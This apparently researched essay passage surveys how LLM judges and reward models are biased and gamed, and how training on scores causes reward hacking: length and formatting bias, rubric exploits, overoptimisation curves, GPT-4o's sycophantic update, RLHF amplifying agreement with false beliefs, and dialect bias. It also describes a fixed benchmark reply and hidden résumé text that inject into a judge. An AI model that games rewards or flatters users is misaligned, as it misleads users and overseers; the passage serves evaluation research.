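Longer answers often contain more useful detail, so a judge can come to treat length itself as a sign of quality. Soumik tested this by having judges compare answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that should have been no better. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. It was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 and 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. All five judges preferred a complete answer to a truncated version of it at least 88 percent of the time, so they could recognise when extra length was useful.

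The newer judges tested by Lukassen and colleagues mostly penalize padding. Padding the better answer in a pair makes them choose the worse one more often. Some of these changed verdicts may be right rather than biased, because the two answers in each pair reached the same correct result and differed mainly in clarity, and padding can make a clear answer less clear.

The best-known correction for length comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, and the model's score is its win rate. The correction fits a regression that, in simplified form, is

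log-odds of a win = a + b · L + c

Here a is the model's advantage over the reference model, L is the difference in length, b is how strongly the judge responds to length, and c adjusts for the particular prompt. Setting L to 0 estimates how often the model would win if its answers were the same length as the reference answers. If a is 0.2, the length term is 0.6 and c is 0, setting L to 0 lowers the win rate from 69 to 55 percent.

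The correction made the benchmark much harder to game by changing response length. When Dubois and colleagues told one model to be brief or wordy, its uncorrected win rate ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 percent, while its corrected win rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent.

However, a regression doesn't separate padding from substance. Suppose one chatbot answers all three parts of a customer's question and another answers only two. The first reply will be longer because it is more complete, and the correction may take away some of the credit it deserves.

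Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote between two anonymous chatbots' replies, uses a similar correction called style control. Its regression includes reply length and the number of headings, lists and bold passages. The correction covers only these features, so a chatbot that wins votes by flattering people would keep its advantage.

Formatting can sway automated judges more than people. Soumik compared plain prose with the same content in Markdown, with headings and lists. The judges' bias towards Markdown ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a subset of 30 pairs, two human annotators preferred Markdown 57 percent of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it 73 to 97 percent of the time. With only two annotators, this large gap may partly reflect their personal taste.

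### A judge's own model family

A judge that often picks its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because its answers may be better. Even when it picks its own wrong answers, it may be unable to tell that they are wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answers with how often it prefers wrong answers from a model of similar ability. If the rates are 40 percent and 36 percent, only the 4-point difference suggests self-preference.

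The same problem arises with model families. Awuni and colleagues had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare answers from all four. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers an average of 0.497, where 1 is a win and 0.5 a tie, while the other three judges gave them only 0.421. Having a Yi judge therefore raised Yi's score by 7.6 percentage points. The Yi judge's scores alone make it look unbiased, because it gave the other families' answers about the same average. Every family scored higher with its own judge, by between 3.4 points (Llama) and 8.4 points (Gemma), with an average of 6.7. Adjusting for human opinions of the answers didn't reduce the estimated effect.

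The leading explanation is familiarity. Language models work by predicting text, and the judges assigned about twice the probability to each token of their own family's answers as to each token of other families' answers. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61 percent. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because something else about the family's writing could make it both more predictable and more highly rated by the judge.

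The effect may not occur in every judge. *Play Favorites* (2025), which also adjusted for quality, found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones. All of these judges are now old, so the size of the effect in the newest models is uncertain.

An average advantage of 6.7 points could easily change a ranking. Awuni and colleagues note that it is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in a top ten from length-controlled AlpacaEval. The usual remedy is a panel of judges from different companies, but the results depend on which judges are chosen. Other combinations changed the result of 18.5 percent of comparisons relative to a panel balanced by model family.

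Panels of judges help less with weaknesses that their members share. Lukassen and colleagues found that prompts that flipped the verdicts of the 2026 judges also tended to flip those of the typed decision models, with a correlation of 0.95. Adding one kind of judge to a panel of the other would therefore leave many of the same mistakes.

### Emotion and confidence

Judges haven't become less sensitive to emotional tone. Lukassen and colleagues used maths and science answers that a language model had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or afraid. Rewriting the better answer this way cut a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99 to 42 percent. But the rewrites may also have made the answers less clear. One angry version includes the line "Do I have to spell it out for you?" before the sum, and a teacher might reasonably mark it down too.

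Confident wording has a more consistent effect. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models gave confident answers to job-interview questions an average score of 3.28, compared with 2.61 for hedged versions of the same answers. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two competing answers more assertive, which raised its chance of winning by roughly 4 to 11 percentage points under an ordinary prompt. The most resistant prompting method kept the rise to 2 points or less, while another made the effect larger. Confidence is superficial only if the evidence is equally strong in both versions, since a doctor who is sure of a diagnosis should sound surer than one who is guessing.

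Emotion is more appropriate in conversations about personal matters, but judges can overrate it there too. In *Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), 17 models talked with simulated users, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the replies. In a pilot, five people rated 59 turns from ten of the dialogues on a 1-to-5 scale. Gemini rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's empathy 0.82 points higher than people did, which the researchers attribute to Gemini's preference for Claude's "florid empathic style".

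The pilot didn't include a plainer version of the same replies, so floridness is only a plausible explanation. It also had only six or seven turns per model on average, across nine models. The annotators could see the judge's scores while they rated, which probably pulled their ratings towards the judge's. If so, the real gap between the two sets of scores is larger than reported.

The judge also overrated empathy more as conversations went on, by 0.18 points in early turns and 0.50 in later ones. If the first two turns count as early, the average overrating would be 0.34 points in a four-turn conversation and 0.44 in a ten-turn one. A company that averaged these scores would slightly favour chatbots that kept people talking.

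Gong and colleagues also rescored 46 dialogues with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On a scale from 0 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.6's empathy score fell by 61 points in one set of dialogues, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose by 31 in another. The researchers describe the change as a general difference in strictness that leaves the rankings intact. But the data can't establish that the rankings are stable, because the shifts are so uneven and there are only about four dialogues per model in each set.

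### Empty answers and selective submissions

A developer who knows what raises a score can raise it without improving the product. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Xiaosen Zheng, Tianyu Pang and colleagues tested an extreme case, a program that gave the same reply to every prompt. The reply answered none of the questions, yet it achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 percent on AlpacaEval and scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

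The program exploited the fact that a judge receives its instructions and the answers as one stream of text, so an answer can interfere with the instructions. Correcting for length did nothing to prevent this. The judges were models from 2024, and newer ones may resist better, but the test remains useful because any benchmark that gives a high score to a fixed, irrelevant reply isn't measuring response quality.

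A company can also inflate its score on a leaderboard based on human votes by testing many model variants privately and publishing only the best result, part of which will be luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and random error in their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

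The leaderboard's operators replied that the study's simulations were flawed, that other developers could also test variants privately, and that released models continue to collect fresh votes. If the early votes are excluded, fresh votes remove the part of a score that came from luck, but developers still gain an advantage by choosing the variant voters like best when the variants really differ.

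Llama 4 also showed why readers need to know exactly which model earned a score. Meta advertised the ranking of an experimental version tuned for conversation, but the version it released to the public ranked far lower. The leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the two versions differed, and that style and tone had contributed to the experimental version's success.

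### Auditing the rubric

Some weaknesses come from the rubric rather than the judge. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge whose rubric asks whether a shop's replies are "helpful, factual and clear" may give a high score to a fluent reply that promises 60 days for returns when the shop's policy allows 30. The paper treats the rubric as part of the measuring instrument, because the same judge produces different measurements with a different rubric.

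PReMISE audits a rubric by checking whether each criterion is well formed, whether different judges give similar scores with it, whether those scores predict human preferences, and how easily a bad response can score highly. For the last check, one language model writes responses designed to satisfy the wording of a criterion while violating its purpose, and a judge scores them from 0 to 10. Another model, which doesn't see the scores, decides whether each response that scored 7 or more is a real success or an exploit. The "verified fool rate" is the share of all attempts that score 7 or more and are judged to be exploits.

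Roy and colleagues compared rubrics from six methods, and none was best on every check. Judges can agree closely because the same trick works on all of them, so their agreement was a poor guide to how easy a rubric was to exploit. Two methods had similar agreement, with alphas of 0.56 and 0.58, but fool rates of 52 and 33 percent.

The researchers then repaired their rubrics. A language model analyzed the cases in which a criterion had failed and proposed changes, such as stating when the criterion applies, listing things that shouldn't earn credit, or capping the score if something essential is missing. The procedure accepted a change only if it lowered the fool rate without reducing agreement between judges (alpha) by more than a set amount. The fool rate fell from 46.4 to 36.0 percent, while alpha fell only from 0.531 to 0.519. Without the limit on lost agreement, the fool rate fell further,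 to 29.9 percent, but alpha fell to 0.488.

This is a worthwhile improvement, but more than a third of the attacks still succeeded, and a stronger attacker might do better. The figures also depend on the model that identified exploits. At least two of three human annotators agreed with 72.7 percent of its exploit labels. If that rate held throughout, the confirmed rates would be about 34 percent before the repair and 26 percent after it, plus any exploits the model missed.

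More detailed criteria aren't necessarily safer. Before the repair, the researchers' own rubrics were easier to exploit than those from three of the other five methods. The researchers suggest that specific wording gave the attacker a more precise target. If a shop tells its judge to reward "an apology, the customer's name and a clear next step", its scores become easier to check, but a reply can also more easily score well without solving the customer's problem.

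### People who know they are being scored

People can also game automated scores, and job applicants have a strong reason to try. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the staffing company ManpowerGroup had found hidden text in about a tenth of the résumés it scanned with AI. Hidden text exploits the same weakness as the fixed benchmark reply, because the software reads it along with the applicant's real qualifications. Applicants could also benefit from removing hedges from their interview answers, which isn't deceptive if they are as sure as they sound.

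These examples concern scores of job suitability. Scores of how well people use AI would create a similar incentive if employers rewarded high scores. Anthropic's AI Fluency Index, for instance, counts how often users question Claude's reasoning. It is a research measure, but if a company graded its staff this way, an employee could ask "Are you sure?" in every conversation without reading the reply. A classifier that detects such questions might give her full credit.

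An employer could make manipulation harder by testing the skill directly, for example by giving staff an AI-written report with a known error and seeing who finds it. Asking "Are you sure?" wouldn't be enough to pass. However, the test would cost more than running a classifier over chat logs, and staff might be more careful in a test than in their daily work.

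## What happens when AI systems are trained or selected on a score

An AI system can game a score even if nobody intends it to, because training and selection both keep whatever scores well. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, when he wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." Here the regularity is the link between a chatbot's scores and its quality, and the pressure comes from using the scores to train or select the chatbot.

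David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) identified four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The definitions in the table follow the summaries in *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020). Each example is a hypothetical case in which the kettle shop trains its chatbot on a satisfaction score.

| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score is quality plus error, so the highest scores tend to include lucky errors | The week's top-scoring reply is good, but not as good as its score |
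| Extremal | The score tracks quality in the usual range but not beyond it | One apology pleases customers, so training leads to replies with six |
| Causal | The score and quality rise together without one causing the other | Informative replies tend to be longer, so the chatbot learns to add padding |
| Adversarial | Someone works to exploit the score | A supplier hides instructions to the judge in its chatbot's replies |

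The regressional form is the easiest to correct for, since anyone who knows how noisy a score is can discount the score accordingly. The extremal form is harder to anticipate, because nothing looks wrong until optimisation goes beyond the range in which people tested the score.

### Picking the best of 100 replies

Suppose a chatbot writes 100 replies to the same message and a judge picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the sum of the reply's quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Scores therefore have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 normally distributed values is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score should be about 1.41 × 2.51, or 3.5, above the average score. Quality and error vary by the same amount, so on average each accounts for half of that gain. The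 winning reply is therefore only about 1.8 better than the average reply.

This is regressional Goodhart, and it is fairly harmless. Selecting with a perfect judge would yield a reply 2.5 better than average, so the noisy judge still achieves 71 percent of the possible gain, which equals the correlation between score and quality. With a correlation of 0.21, the highest that Wang and colleagues found for judges with no information about the user, picking the best of 100 replies would improve quality by only about 0.5.

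The result changes if the judge occasionally makes very large errors. Suppose one reply in 100 promises a refund within the hour, and the judge adds 10 points to each of those replies, although they are otherwise no better or worse than the rest.

| Replies to choose from | Quality gain without the flaw | Quality gain with the flaw | Score gain with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
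| 30 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 7.9 |

Among 100 replies, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one contains the promise, and such a reply is selected almost regardless of the rest of its content. Choosing from 100 replies therefore produces a worse result than choosing from 30, although the score is much higher. If the errors had heavy tails, with no practical limit on their size, ever larger searches would keep turning up larger errors, and the expected quality gain would shrink towards zero.

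When a score's errors are unrelated to quality, the highest-scoring reply is on average at least as good as a random one, though the search may gain nothing. It can be worse than a random one when the errors favour bad replies. For example, suppose the shop never pays refunds within the hour, and replies that promise them are 2 points worse than average. The highest-scoring of 100 replies will then be about 0.5 points worse than a random reply. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising a measure is useless and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution.

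Training can also make a rare error common. A standard method rewards high scores but penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. In the ideal case, this multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(k·r), where r is the reply's score and k is the strength of training, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the refund promise appears in one reply in 10,000 and scores 10, every other reply scores 0, and k is 1. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 replies would select the promise about 1 percent of the time. Training would multiply the promise's original probability by e^10, or about 22,000, and after rescaling it would appear in about 69 percent of replies.

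### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences. When they optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, the gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from the scores of its own replies, the gold score followed this curve:

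R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's reply probabilities have moved from where they started. The constant α reflects how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β reflects how quickly errors reduce the gain. Both constants depend on the reward model's size and training data.

With the square root, the quality gain is nearly proportional to d when the score's errors are well behaved. In the selection example without the flaw, the gain is between 0.92 and 0.94 times d whether the judge picks from 10, 100 or 1,000 replies. β describes how far the curve bends below this nearly straight line.

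If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and falls to zero when d reaches 7.4. The formula implies that, whatever the constants, the gain falls to zero when d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak. Penalizing drift more strongly did not really improve the gold score compared with stopping earlier.

The gold scores came from a model rather than people. Gao and colleagues also warned that the curves might no longer hold once language models could actively manipulate a reward model.

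*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Correcting for reply length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so length can't have been the only weakness. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the best stopping point must also depend on how many human comparisons the reward model learned from, so a company can't safely copy a stopping point from another project.

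### Training on Love reactions

Han and colleagues randomly assigned users of Meta's commercial chatbot to three versions that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted Love (heart) reactions.

| | No weight | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

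The relative gain was large, but it meant about 13 hearts per 10,000 messages instead of 10. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, and the chatbot's tone became more cheerful. Safety scores fell in both trained versions.

The goodbyes arose because users often give a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions, presumably because a question keeps the conversation open. This is an example of causal Goodhart, because a farewell often accompanies satisfaction but doesn't cause it.

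The score's earlier success is consistent with this result. Its correlation of 0.95 with live Love reactions came from versions of the chatbot that Meta hadn't trained to earn them. After training, the score still correctly predicted that Love reactions would increase, but more of them no longer meant a more helpful chatbot. The size of the loss in helpfulness is uncertain, because the helpfulness figures come from a reward model that was also used in the training.

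### Why another Meta team avoided direct optimisation

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers' main reward came from annotators' choices between replies. They also trained models to predict user signals, such as whether someone would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but judged these unsuitable for direct optimisation.

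Feedback often arrives late. If the kettle shop's chatbot asks "Do you want a new lid or a refund?", the customer will probably answer without rating the question, then give a thumbs-up to the solution that the question made possible. A model trained on these ratings would learn to give long answers instead of asking useful questions.

Ratings also cluster at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common. A predictor can then score these pleasantries as if they were what pleased the user, as happened with Meta's goodbyes.

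The balance of positive and negative signals varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor can therefore do well by recognising the kind of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply.

Finally, predictors rely too much on the mood of earlier messages. An angry user, for example, may dislike even an excellent reply. In principle, errors from mood or conversation type cancel out when training compares only replies to the same message, but a predictor that relies on these cues has learned little about which reply is better. Nie and colleagues don't report how much each of the four problems contributed.

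Their main reward could also be overoptimised. The reward model scored version 12 higher than its predecessor in 70.7 percent of comparisons on user conversations, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent, but in only 43.7 percent of comparisons on conversations from internal testing. In a live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9 percent, whereas the previous version had raised it by 18.2 percent. Version 12 also used far more emojis.

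The team now treats a win rate above 65 percent, or a large gap between user and internal conversations, as a warning. The next three versions followed this rule, and engagement rose again. One failure in eight public releases is weak evidence for an exact limit, but a sudden jump in a training score is still worth investigating. Engagement is also an imperfect check, because a version that kept people talking through flattery could pass it.

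### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

A live test did not detect OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind. An update to GPT-4o, fully released by 25 April 2025, made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". As a hypothetical illustration of how this could happen, suppose the main reward scores an honest correction 1 point above flattery, while the thumbs reward scores flattery 2 points above the correction. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs reward 0.2, the correction scores 0.4 points higher overall. If the weights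 are 0.6 and 0.4, flattery scores 0.2 points higher, even though neither reward's scores have changed.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report testing the update without the reward based on users' thumbs ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from that reward. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

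OpenAI's offline tests before the release looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. In a small live test, users seemed to like the new model. Such tests measure thumbs ratings, users' preferences between replies, and usage, among other things, so they could easily miss the same problems as a reward based on thumbs ratings. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive metrics. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

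Users of other chatbots also reward questionable replies, as the higher thumbs-up rates in potentially disempowering Claude conversations suggest.

### When optimisation increases sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition under which training makes a model agree with false beliefs more often. For a message that contains a false belief, the reward gap is the average reward for replies that agree with the belief minus the average for replies that correct it. When optimisation is weak, training makes agreement more common if the gap is positive and less common if it is negative.

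Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20 percent of the time. If every agreeing reply scores 1 point more than every correction, training with strength k = 1 raises that rate to 40 percent. If corrections score 1 point more, the rate falls to 8 percent. A model that starts by agreeing only 1 percent of the time would stay below 3 percent even if agreeing replies had the 1-point advantage, because it has so few of them to amplify. Under strong optimisation, the average score gap may not predict which behaviour increases, since a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can outweigh it.

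Shapira and colleagues tested the condition on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each message and scored them with public reward models. For roughly 30 to 40 percent of messages, the agreeing replies received a higher average reward than the correcting ones.

They then had a reward model choose the best of several replies from a different language model. As the number of replies to choose from grew, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on messages with a positive gap and less often on the others. The same reward model can therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic on some messages and less so on others. Because the gap predicted whether agreement would rise or fall even with another model's replies, a company could measure it before training to find the messages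 where sycophancy is most likely to increase.

People's preferences may explain only part of the gap. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human choices between replies. In one, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent. In another, the figures were nearly equal, at 15.8 and 14.3 percent. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. The researchers didn't train models on these choices, so they couldn't measure how much sycophancy training on even a weak preference would produce.

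Researchers trained a small model using judges with different rubrics. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, one rubric emphasised the value and another emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, models trained with rubrics that emphasised the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of tests, compared with 36.9 percent for models trained with the opposite rubrics. After ten steps, the difference was 0.3 percentage points.

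Some of the rubrics directly rewarded sycophancy. The one for social harmony, written by a language model, favored replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers had chosen the 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. When they tested 20 randomly chosen values, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment is good evidence that a kind-sounding rubric can encourage sycophancy, but weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

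### Training on simulated satisfaction

Who provides the feedback also matters. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a small model to talk with simulated users about their problems, using each user's emotional reaction as the reward. Some users secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of these users from zero to half, then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

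Before training, the model told 34 percent of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong, without naming any fault. Training without validation-seekers barely changed that rate. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points, so it would reach roughly 50 percent if half the users in the pool sought validation.

The model also became more likely to side with posters who had done nothing wrong. The gap between the two groups didn't shrink, so the model could still distinguish who was at fault. It had no way to identify which users wanted validation, so it learned to side with everyone more often. The rate rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked to hear if they were wrong and by 13 for those who made no request, so asking for honesty made little difference.

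When Zhang and colleagues revealed each user's goal during training, the model learned to side with at least 96 percent of users who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became less likely to side with other users. This changed whom the model validated but did not make its validation more accurate.

Scores on standard tests of sycophancy and empathy barely changed, so a company could add such a sycophancy test and still repeat OpenAI's mistake. The effect may differ in size with real users, who could reward validation more or less strongly than simulated ones. But the experiment is a good reason to test a model's responses to at-fault and blameless users separately.

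### Selection by a judge that shares the mistake

Even without flattery, selection can preserve an error that the judge misses. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight short programs in each of 12 rounds. Half of each program's score came from tests, and half from a rating by Claude Opus 4.8. The two highest-scoring programs in each round became the starting point for the next. Separate hidden tests measured whether the programs worked.

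One task was to merge ranges of numbers that overlap or touch. The winning program correctly merged 1–2 with 2–3, but it also merged 1–2 with 3–4, which don't touch. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests. The judge cited the faulty line as a reason for a perfect rating. The gap between score and correctness appeared in the first round, so selection seems mainly to have preserved a mistake the programs already contained.

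Gozel then had the judge solve the task first and accept only programs that matched its solution. This reduced the number of faulty high-scoring programs to zero in both runs. On a task that involved reading durations, however, the judge's own solution was wrong, and this defence raised the number of faulty high-scoring programs from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75.

A small test could have revealed the problem beforehand. When Gozel asked the judge, Opus, to solve each task three times, it solved the range task once and the duration task never. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the range task every time. When Haiku served as the judge under the original procedure, only 4 of 96 programs scored highly while failing the hidden tests. That Opus solved the range task only once also suggests that the defence's perfect result on that task involved some luck, because a wrong solution from Opus would have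 become the standard that every program had to match.

The study covers only four small programming tasks, and two of them showed no problem under either procedure. Its test takes little effort and would still be useful for chatbots. Before the kettle shop uses a judge to rate answers about returns, it should ask the judge the same questions and compare the judge's answers with the shop's policy.

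### Defences

A company can make overoptimisation less likely by limiting training, but it needs a measure other than the training score to tell whether quality has improved. Human ratings that play no part in training are an obvious choice. They are most useful when the raters know more than users do or check the facts, because raters who are as easily flattered as users would miss the same faults. Gozel's hidden tests provided a separate check of this kind for programs, and the Reddit verdicts provided one for advice about disputes.

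Automated judges not used in training are cheaper than people, but they may share the training judge's mistakes. Disagreement between judges is still informative, as the two win rates for version 12 showed.

Judges also become outdated as the system they score improves. In the CharacterFlywheel project, a reward model trained on data up to October 2024 picked the reply annotators preferred in only 55.7 percent of comparisons from November, close to chance. A version also trained on the November data reached 72.5 percent.

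*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) applies the same idea to rubrics. One model reads several replies from the current chatbot and writes weighted yes-or-no criteria for comparing them, and another model applies the criteria. Training rewards the rubric writer for criteria that only some of the replies meet. A criterion met by a share p of the replies earns a reward of p(1 − p), which is 0 when all of them pass and 0.25 when half do. A trivial criterion, such as whether a reply contains a semicolon, could also divide the replies, so the rubrics must reproduce known rankings of other replies as well. In a second round of training, updated rubric writers produced larger improvements than outdated ones on all four writing and conversation benchmarks.

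User signals can still help if companies limit their influence. Nie and colleagues use predicted thumbs-up ratings and continued conversations only to help rank candidate replies when selecting training examples. The ranking still favours replies likely to earn a thumbs-up, but the choice in each round is limited to replies the chatbot already writes. The team reports that this prevents overoptimisation, though it didn't publish a direct comparison with training on the signals. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted Love reactions only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness, so that a high Love score can't make up for an unhelpful answer.

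Correcting the reward may not remove a chatbot's habit. In one test, Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model, but the chatbot's average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the chatbot imitating emojis from earlier in the conversation. Developers therefore need to check the training conversations as well as the reward.

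Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score when a reply agrees with a false belief. If agreement always scores 1 point more than correction, a penalty of 1 point cancels the advantage. This requires software that reliably recognises false beliefs and subtle agreement, and a chatbot could learn to exploit the software's errors. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their penalty in training. Zhang and colleagues tried other penalties on endorsement, but don't recommend them because the results varied so much between training runs.

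### When optimising a score improves quality

Training on a score can still work. Before the public launch of the CharacterFlywheel model, human raters compared successive versions with GPT-4o without relying on the reward model's scores. They preferred version 3 in 37.4 percent of comparisons and version 7 in 46.2 percent. People also slightly preferred new versions to their immediate predecessors, in 50.2 to 52.5 percent of comparisons, while the reward model predicted 53.6 to 57.6 percent. The reward model correctly predicted improvement but overestimated its size, much like the noisy judge in the selection example. The human raters judged how engaging the replies were, so these results provide little evidence about accuracy.

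In the DynamicRubric study, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on open-ended requests, using only scores from changing rubrics as the reward. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which relies on a judge, rose from 38.5 to 67.1 percent. With fixed rubrics from a much larger model, it reached 58.5 percent. The model trained on changing rubrics also improved on maths, science and coding tests, which measured correctness and played no part in the reward. A more persuasive style can't make a wrong maths answer right, so the model must have gained more than an ability to please judges.

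Tencent then used the method to train a model that now answers tens of millions of WeChat Search requests a day. In a live test, people searched more, spent longer on the service and gave more positive signals than with the previous model. Tencent withheld the size of these gains, and all three measures could rise without better answers, so the maths, science and coding results are stronger evidence that quality improved.

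## Dialect, language and demographic bias in scoring

A judge shows differential error when its errors differ in size or direction between groups whose exchanges are equally good. A gap in average scores isn't enough to establish this. If a chatbot misreads one group's messages more often, that group will have worse conversations, and an accurate judge will give those conversations lower scores. Adjusting the scores to close the gap would hide a fault in the chatbot.

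Suppose 8 percent of conversations are truly bad in each of two groups, A and B. A judge flags 70 percent of the bad conversations in both groups, but it wrongly flags 5 percent of the good conversations in group A and 12 percent of those in group B.

| Share of all the group's conversations | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly bad | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Bad and flagged | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Good but flagged | 4.6% | 11.0% |
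| Reported as bad | 10.2% | 16.6% |

The company would report bad rates of about 10 and 17 percent, and readers would conclude that the chatbot serves group B much worse.

If group B is small, its higher error rate barely changes overall agreement. The judge labels 93.0 percent of A's conversations correctly and 86.6 percent of B's. If B accounts for 5 percent of traffic, the overall figure is 92.7 percent, only 0.3 points below A's. A random validation sample of 1,000 conversations would include about 50 from B, 46 of them good. If the judge wrongly flagged five of those 46, the 95 percent interval for its false-alarm rate in B would run from about 5 to 23 percent, so the company couldn't rule out that B's rate was the same as A's.

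Two groups can also get equal scores when one received worse service. Suppose 16 percent of group B's conversations were bad, twice group A's share, but the judge caught only 40 percent of them and wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of B's good ones. It would then flag about 10 percent of conversations in each group. For the same reason, the similar AI Fluency rates that Anthropic found across six languages don't show that its classifiers were equally accurate in all six.

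Much of the research on dialect concerns African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many African Americans speak and that has its own consistent grammar. Researchers compare it with White Mainstream English, though some call the two varieties African American English and Standard American English. Some of this research tests what models write rather than how they score. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (Deas, Grieser and colleagues, 2023) found that language models had more trouble interpreting and producing AAL than mainstream English. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) reports that models' explanations differed in reading level when the prompt was in AAL. A lower score for an AAL speaker's conversation may therefore sometimes be correct, because the model's responses were worse.

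### Where dialect enters a score

Dialect can affect a score through the user's messages, the AI's reply, or the user's reaction when a classifier treats it as feedback. Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle lid speaks AAL and writes "Ain't nobody told me I had to send it back." A judge that reads the whole transcript might rate the exchange as less clear or less polite because of his wording. If the chatbot answers in AAL too, a reward model might score the reply lower than the same content in mainstream English. If he ends with "Ain't nobody ever fixed something for me that fast", a classifier might misclassify the message as a complaint because of the negatives.

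These routes need separate tests because a company could fix one and leave the others. For example, a judge given only the chatbot's replies can't react to the customer's grammar, but the company's feedback classifier still can.

### Reward models and African American Language

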